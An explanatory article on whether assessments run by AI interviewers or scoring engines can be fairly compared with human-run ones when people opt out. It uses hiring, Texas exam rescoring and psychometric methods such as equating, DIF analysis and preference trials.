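# Fairness and comparability when people can opt out of AI-mediated evaluation

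## What happens when someone asks not to be evaluated by an AI?

An AI-mediated evaluation is an assessment of a person in which AI conducts the interview or test, scores it, or makes the decision. Employers use such evaluations to screen job applicants, and some schools and universities use software to mark essays. Some organisations let people ask for a human evaluator instead, so people assessed by AI may compete with people assessed by humans for the same job or university place.

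Hiring offers the clearest examples. SHRM, a professional association for human-resources staff, reported in July 2026 that AI interviewers, which hold structured interviews by chat, voice or video, had spread fastest where recruiters may have to screen hundreds or thousands of applicants for one campaign. Part of the pressure comes from applicants, who now use AI to send out far more applications. The recruiting-software company Greenhouse surveyed 2,832 job seekers in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Australia and Germany, and at least four in five said a company had rejected them in the past year without a conversation, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026). Software did not necessarily make those decisions, since a recruiter may have read the application and not called.

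### Four stages of an evaluation

An evaluation can have four stages. First, the assessor draws out a performance by holding an interview or setting a test. Scoring then turns the performance into a number, grade or ranking. A decision follows, and a person may then review the case. AI can take over one or more of these stages.

Sometimes the AI only conducts the interview. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises an experiment by the economists Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi with 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. They randomly assigned some applicants to a human interviewer and some to an AI voice agent, and let the rest choose. People made the hiring decisions.

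The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data-protection law, asked employers how they automate recruitment. Its *Key findings* reports that some use software to score transcripts of interviews, including interviews held in person. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* includes a case study in which an employer runs a chat-based assessment with set questions early in recruitment, and software scores the answers.

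It can be hard to establish whether a person or the software makes the decision. An employer may describe its software as support for a recruiter who, in practice, rejects everyone the software ranks low. The ICO suspected that some employers had misjudged their tools in this way. It saw the problem most clearly when candidates were rejected, because reviewing every candidate properly takes up the time the software was meant to save.

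*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment AI, divides the work more finely, into extraction, recall, filtering, ranking, judgment, action and outcome. It also records what a system may do in the workflow separately from who makes the final employment decision, because a system allowed to send messages or update records does not necessarily choose who gets hired. None of the 40 works coded in the review establishes that software can safely make the final hiring decision.

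The four stages also fit evaluations outside hiring. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that Texas introduced an automated engine in December 2023 to score written answers on its state school exams, known as STAAR, and that people review a quarter of the scores. State officials stress that the engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT, because it does not learn from one answer to the next. That distinction makes little difference to the student, whose first score may come from a program in either case.

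In autumn 2025, Virginia Tech replaced one of the two people who scored each of an applicant's four short admissions essays with an AI model, Fortune (2025) reported. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) explain that a second person reads the essay if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. When both readers were human, the threshold was four points. Virginia Tech uses this double scoring, in which a human and an AI independently score the same work, for every essay, so all applicants go through the same process. The AI's score serves only to confirm the human one.

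A loan application and a paper under peer review go through the same stages. The lender collects financial records and the journal collects a manuscript. Scoring or judging comes next, then a decision, and perhaps a second look.

AI can be used at any of these stages, so "opting out" can mean different things. An applicant who asks for a human interviewer may still receive an AI score if the employer runs the transcript through the same software it uses for everyone else. An applicant who asks not to be scored by AI may still be interviewed by one.

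### Four ways out

A person who does not want an AI evaluation, or cannot take it as offered, may have four options. They can opt out by asking, before the decision, to be evaluated without the AI. They can appeal by asking a human to reconsider after an AI decision. They can ask for an accommodation, which is a change in testing conditions that removes a barrier. For example, a person with a disability might get extra time. An accommodation is supposed to leave what is being tested unchanged. Finally, they can withdraw from the evaluation.

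Suppose Dana is one of 300 applicants for three customer-service jobs. An AI voice agent interviews all the applicants and scores them out of 10. The software drops anyone who scores below 6, and a hiring manager chooses from the rest.

What happens after a candidate opts out depends on the employer and the software supplier. Clara.Works' *Candidate guide*, written for people invited to interview with an AI called Clara, says that candidates can opt out by clicking a support icon before or during the interview, without giving a reason. Clara then does not score the session, and the application goes to a human recruiter, tagged "Requested by human" in the client's dashboard. Classet's *Can candidates opt out of the AI interview process?* says that Classet moves such applicants into a separate stage, labelled "AI Opt-Out" for instance, so that recruiters can follow up manually. Bullhorn's *Adding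 Opt-Out and Accommodation Paths to Your Screener Workflow* advises recruiters that they can offer a text-based or human-led alternative. NYSSCPA's *Opting out of AI Screening of Job Applications Comes with Risks* (2024), drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, warned that opting out did not guarantee that a person would look at the application.

If all goes well, a recruiter evaluates Dana and writes notes on her. Nearly all of her 299 competitors have a score out of 10 from the same AI, so the hiring manager has to fit her unscored file into a scored list, and may also see a tag showing that she asked for a person. Clara.Works and Classet both promise that the request will not count against her. Even if the employer keeps that promise, the recruiter may not rate her as highly as the AI would have.

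Now suppose Dana takes the AI interview, scores 5.4, is rejected and appeals. A person reads the transcript or watches the recording. The interview was still with an AI, so if Dana spoke stiffly to the voice agent, the reviewer sees a stiff interview. To decide whether she should have passed, the reviewer compares her with the people who did. Rejected applicants who did not appeal keep their AI scores, and so do applicants who passed because of a lucky score, since they have no reason to appeal.

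Human review of an appeal also helps only if the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome. *Humanless Resources?* describes how the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026 and found that recruiters could not edit the software's scores. On Talenteria, a recruiter could still move a candidate from the reject folder to the accept folder, but the low score stayed on the file, where the next colleague could see it. Talenteria says that recruiters can now replace the score with their own.

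In Texas, requests to rescore written answers on the state reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 a year later and 64,489 in spring 2026. People did all the rescoring, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. Computers had first graded 58 percent of the raised scores and people the other 42 percent, but we can't tell which of the two errs more often without knowing the number of requests in each group. Menchaca quotes Allison Matney, a school-accountability specialist, who attributes the rise to superintendents telling one another that they could ask for rescoring. If Matney is right, a student's chance of a second reading has depended partly on whether the local superintendent had heard about the option.

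Suppose Dana is hard of hearing and asks, as an accommodation, for a person to caption the interview. If the employer agrees, the AI still asks her the same questions and scores her answers, and her score is treated as comparable to the other 299. If the employer refuses, her score goes into the same list, but it reflects the barrier as well as her answers. The ACLU (2025), the American civil-liberties organisation, alleges something close to this in a complaint about Intuit, a software company. It says a Deaf applicant for a manager's job asked for human-generated captions in an interview run on HireVue, an interviewing platform. The ACLU says Intuit did not provide them, and that the feedback she received after being turned down for the job advised her to "practice active listening."

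An accommodation can also move a person to the human track. Clara.Works says a human-conducted interview may be available as an accommodation after the company assesses the request under applicable law. The same recruiter may therefore interview one person who could not use the AI interview and another who disliked the idea of it.

Last, Dana may drop out by closing the browser window. In a Greenhouse survey, 38 percent of candidates said they had dropped out of a hiring round at some point because of an AI interview (Burleigh, 2026, *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round*). If Dana drops out, the employer fills its three posts from a smaller pool, without judging her or comparing her with anyone, and has no record of how she would have done.

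### Construct, reliability and validity

Judging whether Dana's results on the two tracks would mean the same thing requires three ideas from educational and psychological testing.

The construct is the quality an assessor sets out to measure. For Dana's job, it might be skill at solving customers' problems. Interviews always pick up other things too. When Privacy International tested Talenteria, the AI interviewer sometimes asked the same question twice or fell silent until the candidate prompted it. An employer hiring a legal officer, one of the two jobs in the test, does not mean to measure how calmly candidates respond when software malfunctions, though that may be a useful trait.

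Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. If a quarter of the variation in a set of interview scores comes from chance, the reliability is 0.75. Scores can vary considerably by chance. When Privacy International set up ten identical listings for the legal officer's job and sent the same CV to each, Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. The testers then set a cut-off of 6, which should have rejected two of the ten identical candidates. They also gave the AI interviewer the same scripted answers repeatedly, and its scores for that job ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. These tests don't give a reliability figure, because that would also require knowing how widely scores vary among applicants who really differ.

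Talenteria (2026) replied, with some justification, that its product had changed since the test and that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. Privacy International tested only the software, so its results don't show whether a recruiter would have been more consistent.

Validity is how well the evidence supports using a score for a given purpose. A consistent score can still be a poor basis for hiring. Privacy International had ChatGPT write a CV for a technologist's job from the job description and submitted it unedited, with template text where the degree and university should have been. Talenteria scored it 4.57 every time but one, when it gave 4.4. A human-written CV for the same job never scored above 3.3, and its scores varied far more. An employer relying on these scores would have consistently preferred a candidate with no stated education. Human judgment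 has validity problems too. In the Greenhouse survey of 2,832 job seekers, the most common complaint about human interviews, made by 32 percent, was that the interviewer had decided on first impressions.

### One place, two tracks

Suppose an employer has one opening left and two candidates for it. Dana opted out of AI evaluation and got a 7 out of 10 from a recruiter. Omar got a 6.5 from the AI. Dana's score is higher, but if the recruiter rates everyone about a point higher than the AI would, the AI would have given Dana about a 6, and the job should go to Omar. Even if the recruiter and the AI each rank their own candidates perfectly, the employer can still pick the wrong person when it combines the two lists.

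It could also be that Dana is better than Omar, that she did better with a person than she would have with a voice agent, or that the half-point is chance. The employer sees 7 and 6.5 in every case. To tell these explanations apart, it would need some applicants whom both the recruiter and the AI had assessed. If the opt-out works as promised, there are none, because Clara does not score the session when an applicant asks for a person.

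## When are two ways of assessing people comparable?

Comparability is the degree to which a result means the same thing whichever track produced it. An employer relies on it when choosing between Dana, who got a 7 from a recruiter, and Omar, who got a 6.5 from an AI. Exam boards faced the same problem long before AI interviewers existed. In the early 1990s, the SAT, an American university-entrance exam, had a new version at every national test date so that nobody would have seen the questions before. Cook and Eignor (1991) explain in *IRT Equating Methods* that nobody can write many versions that are exactly alike, so some students may gain because they took an easier or more reliable one.

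Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and other mental qualities, handle this by equating. They convert scores on one version to the scale of another, so that anyone using the scores can treat them as coming from the same test. The simplest conversion uses the average and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. Suppose a large group of applicants took both interviews. The AI's scores averaged 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the recruiter's averaged 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2. Omar's 6.5 is one standard deviation above the AI's average. It converts to the score one standard deviation above the recruiter's average, which is 7.7, and Omar now beats Dana. In general, a score x from the AI converts to

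recruiter's average + (recruiter's SD ÷ AI's SD) × (x − AI's average).

Another method, equipercentile equating, matches ranks. If 84 percent of the group score below 6.5 with the AI, then 6.5 converts to the recruiter score that 84 percent of the group fall below.

Either method produces a conversion between any two sets of scores, even from a spelling test and a running race, but whether the conversion means anything depends on the tests. The psychometricians Neil Dorans and Paul Holland warned that when a conversion is inappropriate "there is rarely any indication in the data to alert us". Fisher (2001) quotes this warning in *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a critical review of their work.

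### What equating requires

*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) lists five requirements for equating two tests. The tests must measure the same construct and be equally reliable. Converting a score from one test to the other and back must return the original score, and the conversion must be the same whichever population supplies the data. Finally, it should not matter to anyone which test they take.

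A recruiter and a voice agent can ask the same questions and follow the same scoring guide, but they may not measure the same construct. Dorans and Holland admit that it is hard to identify what a test measures. They say that in practice competent judges read both tests and decide whether they look alike, and that tests sharing a blueprint meet the same-construct requirement by definition. Fisher disputes this, because questions written to one blueprint may not all measure what their writers intended. The objection is stronger for interviews, where the blueprint covers the questions but not everything else that can affect a score. For example, a recruiter may favor a candidate who shares a hobby, and a voice agent may mark down a long pause.

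Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, adds a sixth requirement, that people take both tests under the same conditions, including instructions, timing, aids, scoring procedures and mode of delivery. A human interview and an AI interview don't meet this requirement because they are different modes of delivery. Moses does not expect studies that compare modes to produce interchangeable scores, though they can make score reporting fairer or at least better informed. Such studies look for a mode effect, a change in a person's result caused by how the assessment is given. Some reviews have found paper and computer scores comparable more often than not, while other studies suggest that computers favour some groups. Replacing a recruiter with a voice agent is presumably a bigger change than replacing paper with a screen.

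The human track can fail this requirement on its own. If Dana meets a patient recruiter and another applicant who opted out meets a hurried one, they have taken different tests. This is an old problem. Moses traces standardised testing back to 1845, when the American educator Horace Mann tried to control for differences in topics and examiners in oral exams.

An employer has no particular reason to expect its tracks to be equally reliable, though it could check. A voice agent may ask everyone the same questions and still score inconsistently, and five recruiters may each score consistently but disagree with one another. The employer could make the two reliabilities match by adding random noise to the scores from the more reliable track. Brennan (2010), in *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating*, calls this obviously inappropriate, since it makes the better test worse. Lengthening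 the less reliable interview would make more sense, because longer tests are generally more reliable.

Symmetry requires a conversion to work in both directions. If a 6.5 from the AI becomes a 7.7 from a recruiter, a 7.7 from a recruiter must become a 6.5 from the AI. This applies to the conversion formula, not to the interviews. Both methods described above are symmetric, so an employer can always meet the requirement by using either one.

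The conversion must also be the same in every population. Suppose applicants who speak English as a second language average 0.2 standard deviations below the overall average with recruiters, but 0.5 below it with the AI. A conversion calculated from all applicants would then put this group's scores 0.3 standard deviations too low, or 0.36 points on the recruiter's scale. Dorans and Holland devised measures of how far conversions differ between groups. They showed that when every group's conversion is a straight line with the same slope, these measures depend only on standardised gaps like the ones above.

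The employer could give the group its own conversion, but then two people with the same AI score would get different converted scores because of their first language. The employer also can't tell from the gaps whether the AI underrates the group or the recruiters overrate it.

### Lord's equity condition

The last of the five requirements comes from the psychometrician Frederic Lord. Under a definition that Cook and Eignor quote, two tests are equated only if it is "a matter of indifference to each examinee" which one they take.

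Lord's condition is demanding. In test theory, a person's true score is the average they would get if they could take the test over and over again. Any single result will be somewhat higher or lower by chance. Lord's condition requires that, among people with the same true score, converted results on one test have the same distribution as results on the other, so that their chance of getting any particular score is the same whichever test they take.

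Lord showed that this holds only if both tests are perfectly reliable or if they are strictly parallel, meaning that nobody could tell them apart. No real test is perfectly reliable, and scores on strictly parallel tests don't need converting, so, as Brennan notes, people sometimes say that equating under Lord's definition is "either impossible or unnecessary".

Suppose an AI gives a candidate the same score every time, while a recruiter's scores for the same candidate vary from day to day. Any formula that converts each AI score into one score on the recruiter's scale will also give the candidate the same result every time, so it can't reproduce the recruiter's variation. A candidate who would narrowly pass with the AI is therefore better off staying with it, while one who would narrowly fail is better off trying the recruiter.

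Unequal difficulty is also a problem. A very hard test can't distinguish between weak candidates, because nearly all of them get the lowest marks, but an easier test can. The two tests therefore can't be equally reliable for every group, and Lord concluded that, strictly speaking, their scores cannot be equated.

Van der Linden (2019), in *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited*, found an incorrect statistical assumption in Lord's proof. The theorem still holds, because it follows from the fact that scores are discrete. But after an "obvious relaxation" of the problem, van der Linden reaches the opposite result, that any two tests of the same ability can be equated, whatever their reliability or length.

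An employer with two tracks would still have to show that both interviews measure the same ability. Van der Linden has also proposed conversions that vary with a person's ability, but Moses points out that these probably break the requirements of consistent scoring and of one conversion for every population. Two candidates with the same AI score could get different converted scores, and the employer would need to estimate each candidate's ability to choose the conversion. Van der Linden also argued that equating needs only two requirements. Dorans (2013) replied that the discarded requirements are useful and testable.

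Psychometricians also use weaker versions of Lord's condition. First-order equity requires that people with the same true score get the same result on average from either test. Second-order equity requires that their results also vary by the same amount. Brennan shows that when a straight line relates the true scores on two tests, a conversion based on true scores gives first-order equity whatever the tests' reliabilities. Second-order equity also requires the tests to be equally reliable, under the usual simplifying assumption that chance errors are equally large at every level of ability. Human and AI interviews could therefore give Dana the same expected score but very different chances of scoring far from it.

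### Concordance and prediction

Moses describes the equating requirements as aspirational, and even two versions of the SAT don't meet them perfectly. Testing organisations also link tests that are much further from meeting them, but they make weaker claims about the results.

A concordance matches scores on two different tests, such as the SAT and the ACT, which are rival entrance exams. Researchers take students who sat both exams without a long gap between them and match scores that have the same rank within that group. A university can use the resulting table to set similar entry requirements on the two exams, but the table does not show what a particular ACT candidate would have scored on the SAT.

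The tables for converting between SAT and ACT scores also depend on which test-takers' scores were used to make them. The conversion between the ACT's summed score and the SAT's verbal and maths score differs between men and women and between racial and ethnic groups. Much of the difference arises because maths made up a quarter of the ACT total and half of the SAT total.

An employer could use a concordance to set pass marks that the same share of a reference group would meet on each track. But if rapport counts for half of a recruiter's rating and a quarter of the AI's, an AI score converted to the recruiter's scale would be about right for the average applicant, too low for charming ones and too high for awkward ones. The concordance might also be inaccurate for a different job, since one drawn from a restricted sample may not apply to everyone who takes the tests.

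Prediction instead estimates the score a recruiter would have given Omar, based on his AI score. The estimate depends on the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 0 if they have no straight-line relation and 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line. The formula is the same as before, except that it multiplies the distance from the average by the correlation. If the correlation is 0.6, Omar's predicted recruiter score is 6.5 + 0.6 × 1.2, or about 7.2. If it is 0.3, his predicted score is about 6.9, and Dana gets the job.

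Prediction gives the smallest errors on average, so it is useful for judging how well one interview can stand in for another. But it is not symmetrical. With a correlation of 0.6, Omar's predicted 7.2 converts back to a predicted AI score of 5.9, not 6.5. Prediction is also a poor way to merge two lists, because it pulls only the converted scores towards the average. If the employer predicted recruiter scores for everyone on the AI track, the strongest candidates on that track would lose ground to strong candidates who had opted out and kept their actual recruiter scores, while the weakest would gain ground.

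### Unequal reliability: a worked example

Unequal reliability can matter even when neither track favours anyone. Suppose applicants' ability averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an employer passes everyone who scores at least 1. On both tracks, a person's score is their ability plus a random error that follows a bell curve and averages 0.

On track A, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the scores, which is the square of their standard deviation, is 1 from ability plus 0.25 from error, so reliability is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. On track B, the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so reliability is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5.

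A person of ability 0 passes only if a lucky error raises their score by at least 1. An error that large is two standard deviations on track A, where it happens 2.3 percent of the time, but only one on track B, where it happens 15.9 percent of the time. A person of ability 1.5 passes unless an unlucky error lowers their score by more than 0.5.

| Ability | Chance of passing on track A (reliability 0.8) | Chance of passing on track B (reliability 0.5) |
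|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 84.1% |

Weak candidates should therefore prefer the noisier track and strong candidates the more reliable one. The tracks satisfy first-order equity, because each person's average score equals their ability on both, but not second-order equity, because the error variance on track B is four times as large. Weak candidates gain by opting out of AI evaluation if recruiters are noisier than the AI, and strong candidates gain if the AI is noisier. People may not choose this way in practice, since they would have to know their own ability and which track was noisier.

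People have less incentive to prefer one track over the other when both are highly reliable, because errors are small. With reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, a person of ability 1.5 would pass 98.5 percent of the time on the first track and 93.3 percent on the second. This is why Brennan argues that high reliability matters as well as equal reliability.

### Four things to compare

An employer can check whether its tracks match by comparing average scores, pass rates, error rates and results for subgroups. Tracks that match on one of these may still differ on others.

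In the example, the average score is 0 on both tracks, but 18.6 percent of applicants pass on track A and 24 percent on track B. Only 15.9 percent have an ability of 1 or more. Such a gap can also have causes other than reliability. *A Matter of Indifference* (Center for Assessment, 2019) describes two versions of a school test with virtually the same average score. At a pass mark of 200, their pass rates differ by five percentage points because no result on one version converts to exactly 200. At 198, 199 or 201, the difference disappears. Something similar could happen if a recruiter scored in whole numbers and an AI in decimals. With a pass mark of 6.5, a candidate would need a 7 from the recruiter but only a 6.5 from the AI.

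The employer could equalise the pass rates by raising the mark on track B to about 1.26. Converting track B's scores with the formula that matches averages and standard deviations would have the same effect. But the errors would still be unequal. Track A wrongly fails 22 percent of applicants whose ability is 1 or more, while track B wrongly fails 32 percent of them at the original mark and 41 percent at the higher one. At the higher mark, track B also wrongly passes 11 percent of applicants below 1, compared with 7 percent on track A. Unlike raising the mark, converting track B's scores also pulls them towards the average, so a person of ability 1.5 would average 1.5 on track A but only about 1.19 on track B.

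Error rates are also the hardest of the four to check, because the employer can see scores and pass rates but not ability. It would need other evidence, such as how well people later did the job.

Results for subgroups can differ even when the overall figures match. If the AI rated a tenth of the applicants 0.9 points lower than a recruiter would and everyone else 0.1 points higher, the two tracks would have the same average rating.

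Unequal reliability can also make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a second group has an average ability of −0.5 and the same spread as the first. With a pass mark of 1, 9 percent of the second group pass on track A, about 48 percent of the first group's rate. On track B, 14.4 percent pass, about 60 percent of the first group's rate. The ratio is higher on track B because chance affects the results more there. If the employer tossed a coin for each applicant, both groups would pass at the same rate. An employer that compared only the groups' pass rates could therefore mistake the less accurate track for the fairer one.

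## How can a difference between tracks be told from a difference between the people in them?

Suppose 500 people apply for customer-service jobs at a company. Of these, 400 take an AI interview and 40 percent pass, while 100 opt out and see a recruiter and 50 percent pass. The recruiters may be more lenient than the AI, which would be a mode effect. Or stronger candidates may have opted out, which would be a selection effect, a difference between tracks that arises because different people choose them. Both effects may be present, and they can add up or cancel out. Even equal pass rates wouldn't rule them out, because lenient recruiters could offset a weaker group of candidates.

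### Subtracting one effect from the other

Survey researchers faced the same problem when they let people choose how to answer a questionnaire. People who choose a web form may hold different opinions from people who ask for an interviewer to visit, and the same person may answer differently online than in person. Vannieuwenhuyze, Loosveldt and Molenberghs (2010), in *A Method for Evaluating Mode Effects in Mixed-Mode Surveys*, separated the two effects using a second sample whose members all answered by the same method.

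The data came from the Dutch part of the European Social Survey, a face-to-face study of attitudes. The main sample had 1,294 respondents. In a parallel experiment, people could choose between a face-to-face interview, a phone call and a web form. Of the 352 who took part, 104 answered face to face and 248 by phone or web. One question asked how often politics seemed too complicated to understand, from 1 (never) to 5 (frequently). The face-to-face group in the experiment averaged 3.23 and the phone and web group 3.04, a gap of 0.19.

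The main sample, in which everyone faced an interviewer, averaged 2.95. Both samples came from the same list of households, so the researchers assumed that the people in the experiment would also have averaged 2.95 if all of them had answered face to face. After weighting, 25.5 percent of them did so, and averaged 3.23. The other 74.5 percent would therefore have averaged

(2.947 − 0.255 × 3.231) ÷ 0.745 = 2.85.

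People who chose an interviewer rated politics as more complicated (3.23) than the others did by phone or web (3.04). The others would have reported 2.85 to an interviewer, so the selection effect was 3.23 − 2.85 = 0.38, and answering by phone or web raised their answers by 3.04 − 2.85 = 0.19. The researchers suggest that people overstate how well they understand politics when an interviewer is present. The mode effect hid half of the selection effect, so the raw gap was only 3.23 − 3.04 = 0.19, which would have been a wrong estimate of either effect.

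A company could copy this design by offering most applicants a choice and sending a randomly chosen group straight to recruiters. Suppose recruiters give that group an average score of 6.0, and give an average of 6.8 to the 20 percent of applicants with a choice who opt out. The 80 percent who accept the AI would then have averaged (6.0 − 0.2 × 6.8) ÷ 0.8 = 5.8 with recruiters. If their average from the AI was 5.5, the AI scored them 0.3 points lower than recruiters would have. The remaining 1.0 of the 1.3-point gap between the tracks is a selection effect.

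The subtraction works only if the two samples are alike. In the Dutch study, 51 percent of eligible people responded to the main survey but only 45 percent to the experiment, probably because nobody visited the people who had asked for a web form and never filled it in. The samples had similar ages, education and household sizes, which is reassuring only if those traits correlate with political opinions. A company would face the same doubt if some applicants accepted the AI interview but didn't complete it. The method also measures the mode effect only for people who accepted the AI, so it doesn't show how the AI would have scored Dana, who opted out.

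Some researchers skip the second sample and compare people of the same age, sex and education who answered through different survey modes. In *Evaluating Mode Effects in Mixed-Mode Survey Data Using Covariate Adjustment Models* (2014), the same three researchers warn that this adjustment needs strong assumptions, which its users generally ignore. Two people of the same age and education can differ widely in their political views, or in how well they would handle an angry customer. An employer can do better if it has a measure of the skill itself.

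### Matching people before comparing them

Test makers have a standard method for comparing people of the same ability. They look for differential item functioning (DIF), which is a gap in success on one item between two groups matched on the ability being measured. For example, they might compare how men and women with the same total score on a maths test do on a single question. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains how Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, uses DIF to find questions that may be unfair.

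Applied to an opt-out, the method treats the track as the group and a pass as the item. The company also needs something to match people on, so suppose all 500 applicants took the same written skills test before choosing a track. The company splits them into a low-scoring and a high-scoring stratum and counts passes and fails.

| Written test | AI track: pass (A) | AI track: fail (B) | Human track: pass (C) | Human track: fail (D) |
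|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 160 | 15 | 35 |
| High | 120 | 80 | 35 | 15 |

In the low stratum, 20 percent pass on the AI track and 30 percent on the human track. In the high stratum, 60 and 70 percent pass. Half of each track comes from each stratum, so here the raw pass rates, 40 percent on the AI track and 50 percent on the human track, correctly show that the human track is easier. Now suppose 90 of the 100 people who opted out had come from the low stratum, and recruiters had passed the same 30 and 70 percent. Only 34 would have passed, and the human track would have looked stricter than the AI track even though it was easier for people in both strata.

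The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the strata into one number. The odds of passing are the number of passes divided by the number of fails, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. If N is the number of people in a stratum, the combined odds ratio is

sum of (A × D ÷ N) ÷ sum of (B × C ÷ N).

For the low stratum, A × D ÷ N is 40 × 35 ÷ 250 = 5.6, and B × C ÷ N is 160 × 15 ÷ 250 = 9.6. For the high stratum they are 7.2 and 11.2. Adding across the strata gives an odds ratio of 12.8 ÷ 20.8, or 0.615. An applicant's odds of passing on the AI track are about 62 percent of a similar applicant's odds on the human track. A ratio of 1 would mean no gap.

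ETS multiplies the natural logarithm of this ratio by −2.35 to put it on the scale its test developers use for question difficulty. The logarithm of 0.615 is −0.486, so the ETS value is about 1.14. Zero means no gap, and a positive value means the question is harder for the group in columns A and B, which here is the AI track.

ETS then sorts items into three categories. Category A holds items whose absolute value is below 1 or not significantly different from zero. Category C holds items whose absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. Category B holds the rest. If half the people on one track pass, a value of 1 means about 60 percent of similar people pass on the other, and a value of 1.5 means about 65 percent.

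At 1.14, the example barely falls in category B, a moderate gap in favour of the human track. The standard error, which measures how far chance could move the result, is about 0.58, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 2.3, or from no gap to a very large one. With a common correction for small samples, the gap is no longer significant and the example drops into category A.

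Test developers at ETS pick questions from category A first and may use one from category C only if the test needs it. They must then give written reasons and get a second reviewer's agreement. If a question is found to be in category C after an exam, people who did not work on the test review it, and ETS removes it from the scoring if the reviewers think it may be unfair. A company can't drop a whole track as easily as ETS drops a question, but it can have someone outside the recruiting team look into the cause of a difference between tracks.

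### What a matched gap leaves open

A gap between matched people does not show whether the recruiters are too generous or the AI is too harsh. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that is easier for women than for men with the same overall score. The question is fair on a licensing exam for nurses, because every nurse should know the answer, but it might not be fair on a general-knowledge test. The fairness of a gap depends on what the assessment is for, and Zieky stresses that no statistic can determine whether it is unfair.

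Survey researchers have the same problem when nobody knows the true answers. *Evaluating bias of sequential mixed-mode designs against benchmark surveys*, a study of the Dutch Crime Victimization Survey, estimated bias twice, first against a face-to-face survey and then against a benchmark that drew partly on web answers. Similarly, a company that measures its AI against its recruiters assumes that the recruiters are right, and only outside evidence, such as later job performance, could test that assumption.

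The matching test may not be neutral either. ETS usually matches people on their score on the same test that contains the suspect question, which is circular if the whole test is biased. ETS therefore runs the analysis once, removes questions with large gaps from the matching score and runs it again. Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that this helps to detect unfair questions when most of the gaps favour one group, but can make detection worse when the gaps favouring each group balance out.

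Even a fair test may match people on the wrong thing. Zieky describes a maths test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. People with the same total score are alike in algebra but perhaps not in geometry, so a fair geometry question can show a gap between groups. A written test of product knowledge would have the same flaw if people who speak well tend to opt out. They would pass more often than others with the same written score, but they might have done so with the AI too.

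Chance errors in the matching test also leave part of the selection effect in place. Suppose the people who opt out are really half a point better than the rest and the written test has a reliability of 0.7. Matching on test scores then removes only 70 percent of that difference. Among people with the same score, those who opted out will still be better by 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 points on average, because some of the others reached that score by luck.

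The Mantel-Haenszel number can also miss a real difference. In the earlier example of two tracks with unequal reliability, the pass rate on the noisier track was 15 points higher for people of ability 0.5 and 15 points lower for people of ability 1.5. If each track has equal numbers of people at these two abilities, the odds ratio is exactly 1 and the ETS value is 0. Psychometricians call this pattern non-uniform DIF. The company would see the difference only by looking at each stratum separately.

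### Random assignment

A company can remove the selection effect by asking applicants whether they mind who interviews them and assigning those who don't to a track at random. Any difference between the groups too large to be chance would then come from the track.

But Dana would not be among the volunteers. People who let chance decide probably have weaker feelings about AI interviews than people who opt out, and the track may affect them less. *Patients' preferences within randomised trials* found something similar in medicine. It pooled data from several trials, in which about 57 percent of participants had a preference between the treatments. Those who got their preferred treatment did better than indifferent participants by 0.16 standard deviations. So a treatment with an effect of 0.25 among indifferent patients would have an effect of about 0.41 among those who wanted it.

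A two-stage trial can separate the effect of a track from differences between the people who choose it. Researchers randomly divide participants into two arms. In one arm, researchers assign treatments at random, and in the other, participants choose. *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* sets out a model in which a person's result depends on the treatment they receive, the treatment they prefer, and whether the two match. According to *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial*, the design gives unbiased estimates of the last two effects, called the selection and preference effects.

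In hiring, the company would use the Dutch subtraction twice. The randomly assigned applicants show how all applicants would do on average with a recruiter and with the AI. Subtracting the contribution of people who chose a recruiter from the recruiter average shows how those who chose the AI would have done with a recruiter. Subtracting the contribution of people who chose the AI from the AI average shows how those who opted out would have done with the AI, which nobody could learn from Dana's own file. Jabarian and Reshidi's hiring experiment had a similar design.

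But the design needs some people who dislike AI interviews to take one. If they withdraw instead, the selection effect returns. An employer that has promised a human interviewer to anyone who asks would have to suspend that promise for some applicants to run the trial.

### Double scoring and common tasks

In double scoring, the company has recruiters score a random sample of recorded AI interviews without seeing the AI's scores. No one has to change tracks. Any average difference comes from the scoring, because the performances are identical.

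The sample that gets rescored has to be random. Suppose the AI's scores average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fifth of their variation comes from chance in the scoring. The people the AI gave a 4 include many it underrated by bad luck, so a second scorer who was just as accurate and strict would give them 4.3 on average. Recruiters who rescored only rejected applicants would therefore look more generous than the AI even if they weren't. The Texas rescoring figures have this weakness, because schools chose which answers to send back.

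Double scoring, like an appeal, does not show how the AI changes the interview itself. A company can separate that effect from the difference in scoring if it also randomly assigns volunteers to a recruiter or the AI. If volunteers average 0.8 points more with recruiters than with the AI, and recruiters score recordings of AI interviews 0.3 points higher than the AI does, then about 0.5 points of the gap come from the interview rather than the scoring. This assumes that recruiters judge a recording as they would judge someone in the room.

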